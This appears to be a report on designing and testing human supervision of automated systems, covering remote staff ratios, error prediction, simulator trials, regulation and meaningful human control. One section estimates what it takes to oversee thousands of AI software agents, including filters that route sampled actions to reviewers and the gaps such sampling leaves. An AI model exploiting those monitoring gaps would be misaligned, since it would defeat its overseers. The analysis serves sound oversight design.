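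Waymo's ratio is a poor guide to how many vehicles a person could watch, because its agents do not monitor cars continuously and its fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. The number of rides is a better measure of the agents' work. At 400,000 rides a week, the service averages about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent. Even if every ride produced one request, an agent would have an average of 106 seconds for each, although demand must be well above average at busy times.

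*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that seven American companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate the vehicles' neglect time or check whether staffing is adequate.

The ratio of staff to vehicles also matters less for safety if a vehicle can operate safely without a response. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that if a lorry's request gets no response, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. The company did not disclose its ratio.

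Its remote staff alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes four people, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. If the ferry service runs day and night and needs two supervisors at all times, it has to employ at least eight.

### Supervising thousands of software agents

Software agents can outnumber their supervisors by a much wider margin than vehicles can, because starting another one is easy. The same formula gives a first estimate. If an agent works for 30 minutes between questions and a proper answer takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise at most 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 agents, before allowing for waiting or switching.

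Checking each action takes far more work. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once that each take one action a minute, and a person needs 10 seconds to check an action. The company would need 5,000 people checking at all times. They would probably not check well for long, since testers in the Anthropic experiment described earlier rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

An automated filter could send one action in every thousand to human reviewers. That would still be 30 actions a minute, enough to keep five people constantly busy, so the company would need more than five to keep the queue short. Reviewers would see only the actions the filter selected unless they also checked a random sample of the rest. Sampling would reveal common faults but would usually miss a single harmful deletion.

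Agents that share a model or a service can also fail together, like the cars at the dark signals. If a faulty update made all 30,000 agents request help at once, answering them would take 83 hours of work, even at 10 seconds each. Each agent therefore needs a safe way to pause, and supervisors need commands that apply to many agents at once, such as one that withdraws permission to delete files.

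## Testing the design and checking it in service

The plan for six ferries depends on guesses, such as two minutes for a call and 27 seconds for a takeover, until someone measures them. Teams usually start with the cheapest tests: a desk review, followed by walkthroughs with future supervisors, simulator trials, and then restricted service. A fault that might take an afternoon to correct during the desk review may require rebuilding the control room if it is corrected in service.

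### Predicting errors at a desk

In a desk review, analysts go through the task analysis and ask what the supervisor could get wrong at each step. A common method is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), in which analysts classify each step as an action, a check, a selection, a search for information or a message to someone. Each class has its own list of typical errors. Those for a check include skipping it, doing only part of it and checking the wrong thing. Analysts then record what each credible error would lead to, whether a later step would correct it, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it.

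*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (Lynch, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, applied SHERPA to a remote control centre. The centre's operators will supervise an uncrewed ship that surveys the marine environment out of their sight. The system was still under development, so Lynch built a hierarchical task analysis from training material, design documents and observation of software tests. Three experts with experience of the prototype reviewed the analysis. Only 55 of its 421 operations (13%, although the thesis gives 15%) occur in a survey that goes to plan, and most of those are checks. The other 366 deal with faults and other abnormal situations.

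Lynch identified 510 possible errors, the largest group being 166 omitted actions, such as failing to take manual control. She rated 94% of the errors as unlikely, but 73 of these would affect the ship's safety. One of the worst-rated errors is failing to check the water depth on a chart after the depth sensor fails. Her remedies for 46 key errors include asking operators to confirm a new heading before the ship receives it and showing how far the ship can travel on its remaining fuel.

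Many of the other remedies are extra prompts or more noticeable alerts. Each is sensible by itself, but together they could add to the alarm problems that Cook and Smallman found in unmanned aircraft, and nobody has tested them. Lynch acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that SHERPA does not show how several errors might combine. The method also covers only what the operator does, so the errors do not include loss of the data link, after which the ship would hold its position or go to a safe place by itself. A team therefore also needs a method such as STPA. The predicted errors are still a useful list of events to stage in a simulator.

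### Walkthroughs

In a walkthrough, future supervisors talk through a scenario using sketches or a mock-up of the screens. At each step, the team asks the supervisors what they would notice, what they would do and whether the controls let them do it. A ferry supervisor might point out that the button for stopping a second ferry disappears when the first ferry's camera fills the screen. The team can correct that before anyone writes the software.

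People in a walkthrough tend to describe what they ought to do, and they can take as long as they like to think, so the results cannot show whether 37.5 seconds is enough time to deal with a kayak. Walkthroughs are better for finding missing information, unworkable steps and disagreements about who does what.

### What to measure in a simulator

Simulator trials add time pressure, competing tasks and long quiet periods. Participants should be people who do or will do the job, since students may not know what a paddler is likely to do next.

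Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Which ferry will meet another craft next?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. For workload, people often complete the NASA Task Load Index, which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, say teams should also assess boredom and how people handle surprises during quiet periods.

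| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness probes | What the supervisor knows at that moment | The freeze interrupts the work, and the questions teach people what to watch |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the work felt | People rate from memory; a low rating may mean skill or inattention |
| Takeover time | How soon the supervisor acts or confirms control | A fast action may be wrong, and an average hides the slowest people |
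| Takeover quality | How close the craft came and when the danger ended | The result depends on the scenario, and the other craft's behaviour may hide a poor decision |
| Missed interventions | When the supervisor should have acted but did not | They are rare, and experts may disagree about which were necessary |
| Needless interventions | When the supervisor overrode an AI that was right | The team has to work out what would have happened otherwise |

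Missed and needless interventions have to be assessed together. Suppose 10 of 100 simulated crossings require the supervisor to stop the ferry. Anna stops it 40 times, including all 10 times it was necessary, so she causes 30 unnecessary delays. Ben stops it nine times, always correctly, but misses one case that might have ended in a collision. The test team would recommend Anna's approach if it counted only misses and Ben's if it counted only delays.

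### Sample size and surprise

If supervisors respond correctly to all 300 events in a trial, the result supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that their failure rate is below about 1%. If their true failure rate were 1%, they would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of responding correctly to all 300. After *n* events without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the team would need about 30,000 events without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 470 events instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

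The trials also have to be independent. Thirty events for each of ten people do not count as 300 independent trials, because one person's misunderstanding can affect all thirty of their responses. An unexpected failure surprises a participant only once. Afterwards they watch for the next one, which is probably one reason drivers in the car studies were faster at their second takeover. Even if each of the ferry service's eight supervisors handles one surprise correctly, the upper limit on their failure rate is 31%.

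Small trials are useful for finding design faults. If a confusing display would mislead one supervisor in three, the chance that it misleads at least one of eight supervisors in a trial is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. The team can also learn more by recording margins than by counting successes, because a supervisor who confirms control with one second to spare counts as a success, but such a narrow margin should worry the team.

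Unlike the supervisor, the automatic stop isn't affected by fatigue or expectation, so engineers can test it in tens of thousands of simulated crossings. The argument that the ferry is safe in a rare emergency should therefore depend mainly on the stop, with the supervisor as an additional safeguard. The simulations include only the conditions engineers thought to model, so the team also has to test the stop on the water.

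### A trial with train drivers and controllers

The Dutch simulation for Europe's Rail mentioned earlier, in which controllers' workload rose, shows what a small study can find. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers tested automatic train operation (ATO) at GoA2, with a driver supervising. ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, connected a driving simulator to a room with two traffic controllers and one network controller. Traffic controllers set routes and deal with incidents, while network controllers reroute and cancel trains.

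Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers took part over seven days. Each team worked through one scenario with delayed trains and another with a police operation at Schiphol Airport and a points failure elsewhere. They did both with today's trains, then repeated them with every train running at GoA2.

In the delay scenario, average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers. Workload rose less in the disruption scenario, and the increase was not statistically significant. Participants' trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5.

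The debriefings showed that the automated trains conflicted with existing procedures. Dutch traffic controllers now handle delays locally without changing the planned times. The automated trains follow the planned times, so a network controller has to change the plan whenever one runs late. The new software had moved work from one job to another without anyone redesigning either job. A test of the driver's cab alone would have missed this problem. The controllers judged the current version unacceptable for operational use.

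The workload figures are less reliable than that finding. Every team did the automated runs second, and participants said that knowing the scenarios made these runs easier. This familiarity should have lowered their workload, so it can't explain the increase, but software bugs and unfamiliar equipment might. Only five of the traffic controllers and none of the network controllers already knew this part of the network. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so the researchers did not analyse the performance logs. They also could not simulate an accident or other emergency. The drivers were test drivers who had used ATO before.

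Dressler and colleagues rate the technology at level 5 on the usual nine-level scale of technical readiness, but estimate that it reaches only about level 3 on a similar scale of human readiness. The human readiness scale tracks how far developers have tested a system with the people, roles and procedures it depends on. A project that reports only the technical score can look ready for service long before its staff could use it. Dressler and colleagues therefore advise against basing a business case on these results yet.

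### Limited operation

Before the ferry service begins, the AI could run in "shadow mode", choosing manoeuvres without carrying them out while a skipper steers, so that the team can compare the AI's decisions with the skipper's. The service could then start with two ferries in daylight and calm weather, each with a skipper aboard. The team should decide in advance what results it needs before adding ferries or removing the skippers, because managers with a launch date may be tempted to lower the standard later.

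Even full service provides little evidence about emergencies. At the rates assumed earlier, about 12 crossings a month need help, which is one or two for each of eight supervisors. Limited operation is better at revealing common problems, such as glare on a camera or a badly timed shift change. The log should also record who acted first, because a skipper aboard may solve a problem before the supervisor ashore notices it.

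The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a new code for autonomous ships, known as the MASS Code. The code, published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), lets a ship's flag state issue provisional certificates so that the ship can start operating during full-scale tests. Engineers must first have tested the individual systems, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The flag state then limits the full-scale tests to a certain period and area.

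### Laws, codes and standards

Regulators differ in how much of this work they examine. The most thorough model comes from the nuclear industry. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a guide called NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012, to review the human factors work behind a plant's design. Its 12 elements are:

- programme management;
- operating experience;
- functional requirements and function allocation;
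- task analysis;
- staffing and qualifications;
- important human actions;
- interface design;
- procedures;
- training;
- verification and validation;
- implementation of the design;
- monitoring of human performance.

Validation includes simulator trials in which crews use the complete control room. Reviewers can ask how a company chose its staffing level, as well as whether the finished room works. A harbour ferry doesn't justify as much effort as a reactor, but the list is still useful for finding gaps.

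Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), the person in charge must know what the system can and cannot do, be able to detect and address problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop or change its operation. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

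These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm COBALT gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment come under their own EU product laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, though lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they update those laws. The article also sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of missed interventions, so a company could provide a stop button and training without knowing whether its supervisors would press the button in time.

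The MASS Code has been in effect since 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). The code covers cargo ships, with a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

Under the code, a remote operator should have enough time to gain situation awareness before taking responsibility for a watch. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and not depend on that system. Watchkeeping duties should help people stay attentive, although the code does not specify how.

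One master, ashore or aboard, remains responsible for the ship at all times, but the master should be aboard if anyone else is. A ferry carrying passengers but no crew would not meet that condition even if the code covered it, so the harbour ferry's owners would have to agree other terms with the national authority.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and it must refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This division of work takes more account of Bainbridge's objections than a rule that simply requires someone to monitor the vehicle, but the supervisor must still judge a proposed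 manoeuvre from whatever the cameras show.

### Blame and meaningful human control

A supervisor can satisfy a legal requirement without being able to prevent an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Saghafian and colleagues likewise conclude that responsibility for the consequences ultimately falls on the operator, even though automation has reduced the operator's involvement and understanding.

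Some of the Dutch train drivers shared this worry. They wanted the display to show what the automatic system was about to do, such as when it would brake, because they might have to answer for its errors. The standard European display did not give them enough information to check the system.

The objection is strongest where the design makes a timely response unlikely. A supervisor of six ferries might answer an urgent call a minute late because they were handling a call from another ferry. The manager who chose the staffing level has more control over that delay than the supervisor does. But removing all responsibility from supervisors would weaken their grounds for refusing unsafe work. A master who is legally responsible for a ship has good grounds to refuse to sail in fog or to demand a second person on watch. Responsibility can protect safety in this way if the person has the authority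 to act on it and the company does not punish them for doing so.

Supporters of meaningful human control argue that people must be able to influence what a system does, not just be nominally present. The idea became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person may be a designer or manager rather than the supervisor.

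Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as people's ability to control a system, including its technology and organisation, to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limitations. They consider it more useful than the AI Act's "human oversight" because it extends to design, daily operation and learning from accidents. Article 14 of the Act is itself a rule about design, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. They draw on published research, interviews, workshops and accident cases, but do not test whether organisations that adopt the concept have fewer accidents. The definition also does not specify how much control is enough.

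They do warn that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and respond correctly. When a kayak is 250 m from the ferry, nobody has that long. Meaningful control over that event therefore has to come mostly from earlier decisions, such as those about the ferry's speed, weather limits and automatic stop.

The ferry team could turn the concept into a test. For each duty in the supervisor's job description, it would have to show four things:

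- the supervisor receives the necessary information;
- trials have shown that there is enough time to use it;
- the controls can change the outcome;
- the supervisor may use them without asking permission or losing pay.

If one of these is missing, the team must change the design or formally reassign the duty. The supervisor would fail this test for a swimmer 30 m ahead, because two seconds is too short, so responsibility for that case belongs with the people who designed and approved the automatic braking. The supervisor might pass the test for a decision to suspend the service as fog closes in.

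### Comparing predictions with the log

After launch, the team can compare what supervisors do with what the analysis predicted. The table shows an invented month with 6,000 crossings, using predictions from the earlier detector and takeover examples.

| | Predicted | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that needed a person | 11 | 12 |
| Calls that did not | 120 | 210 |
| Crossings that needed help but raised no call | 0.6 | 3 |
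| Median time to take over | 24 s | 31 s |

The 12 necessary calls are close to the prediction. The 90 extra false alarms are far too many to be chance, and might come from new lights on the quay or a software update. These false alarms could also explain why supervisors have become slower. The team should look for a common cause of the three missed cases now instead of waiting for more, because if the true average were 0.6 a month, only about 2% of months would have three or more. The team learns of misses only from passengers, quay staff and random checks, so the real number may be higher.

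The team should also look for predicted interventions that never appear in the log. Supervisors may not have needed them, or the trigger may not work, and the team can stage an event to find out which. Interventions that nobody predicted are equally useful because they can reveal regular work that the task analysis should include, such as slowing a ferry for children learning to row near the quay.

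German law helps with such comparisons by requiring owners of autonomous vehicles to record when supervisors approve manoeuvres, which commands the vehicle receives from outside and which software version it is running. These records don't show why a supervisor acted, so the team also needs people to report their doubts and mistakes. A supervisor who expects to be blamed for the AI's errors is less likely to report a near miss. Johnsen and Park point to aviation's "just culture", which is part of EU law. It protects staff from punishment for actions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

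### Keeping skills and repeating the analysis

Supervisors also need to practise interventions that they seldom make in service. The manual crossings described earlier maintain steering skills but do not prepare supervisors for a frozen video picture or a passenger overboard, so the service can stage such events unannounced in a simulator. If each of the eight supervisors has one a month, the team observes 96 responses a year. These are not independent trials, but they can show whether responses are getting slower. The scenarios have to change, or supervisors will memorise them instead of learning how to intervene. Under the MASS Code, emergency drills should include remote operators as well as any crew aboard.

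Lynch advises repeating the error analysis as the technology develops, because new designs can introduce new errors. The MASS Code calls for a review of a ship's operating concept after changes to hardware, software, operations or management. If a change undermines the original assumptions, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code gives the example of a control centre that is approved to control one ship and then adds a second.

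Before installing an update, the ferry team can replay recorded crossings, including every past failure, and compare the old and new versions of the AI. It should examine improvements as well as mistakes. If the new version slows down earlier for kayaks, a supervisor who expects the old behaviour may think a thruster has failed and take over needlessly. The team therefore needs to show supervisors the changes before the update goes into service.

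The surroundings can change while the software stays the same. Suppose a new marina opens and each ferry calls for help after an average of 9 minutes instead of 18. In the earlier queue model, the average wait with six ferries rises from 87 to 191 seconds. To bring it back to about 87 seconds, the service would have to go from six ferries per supervisor to four.
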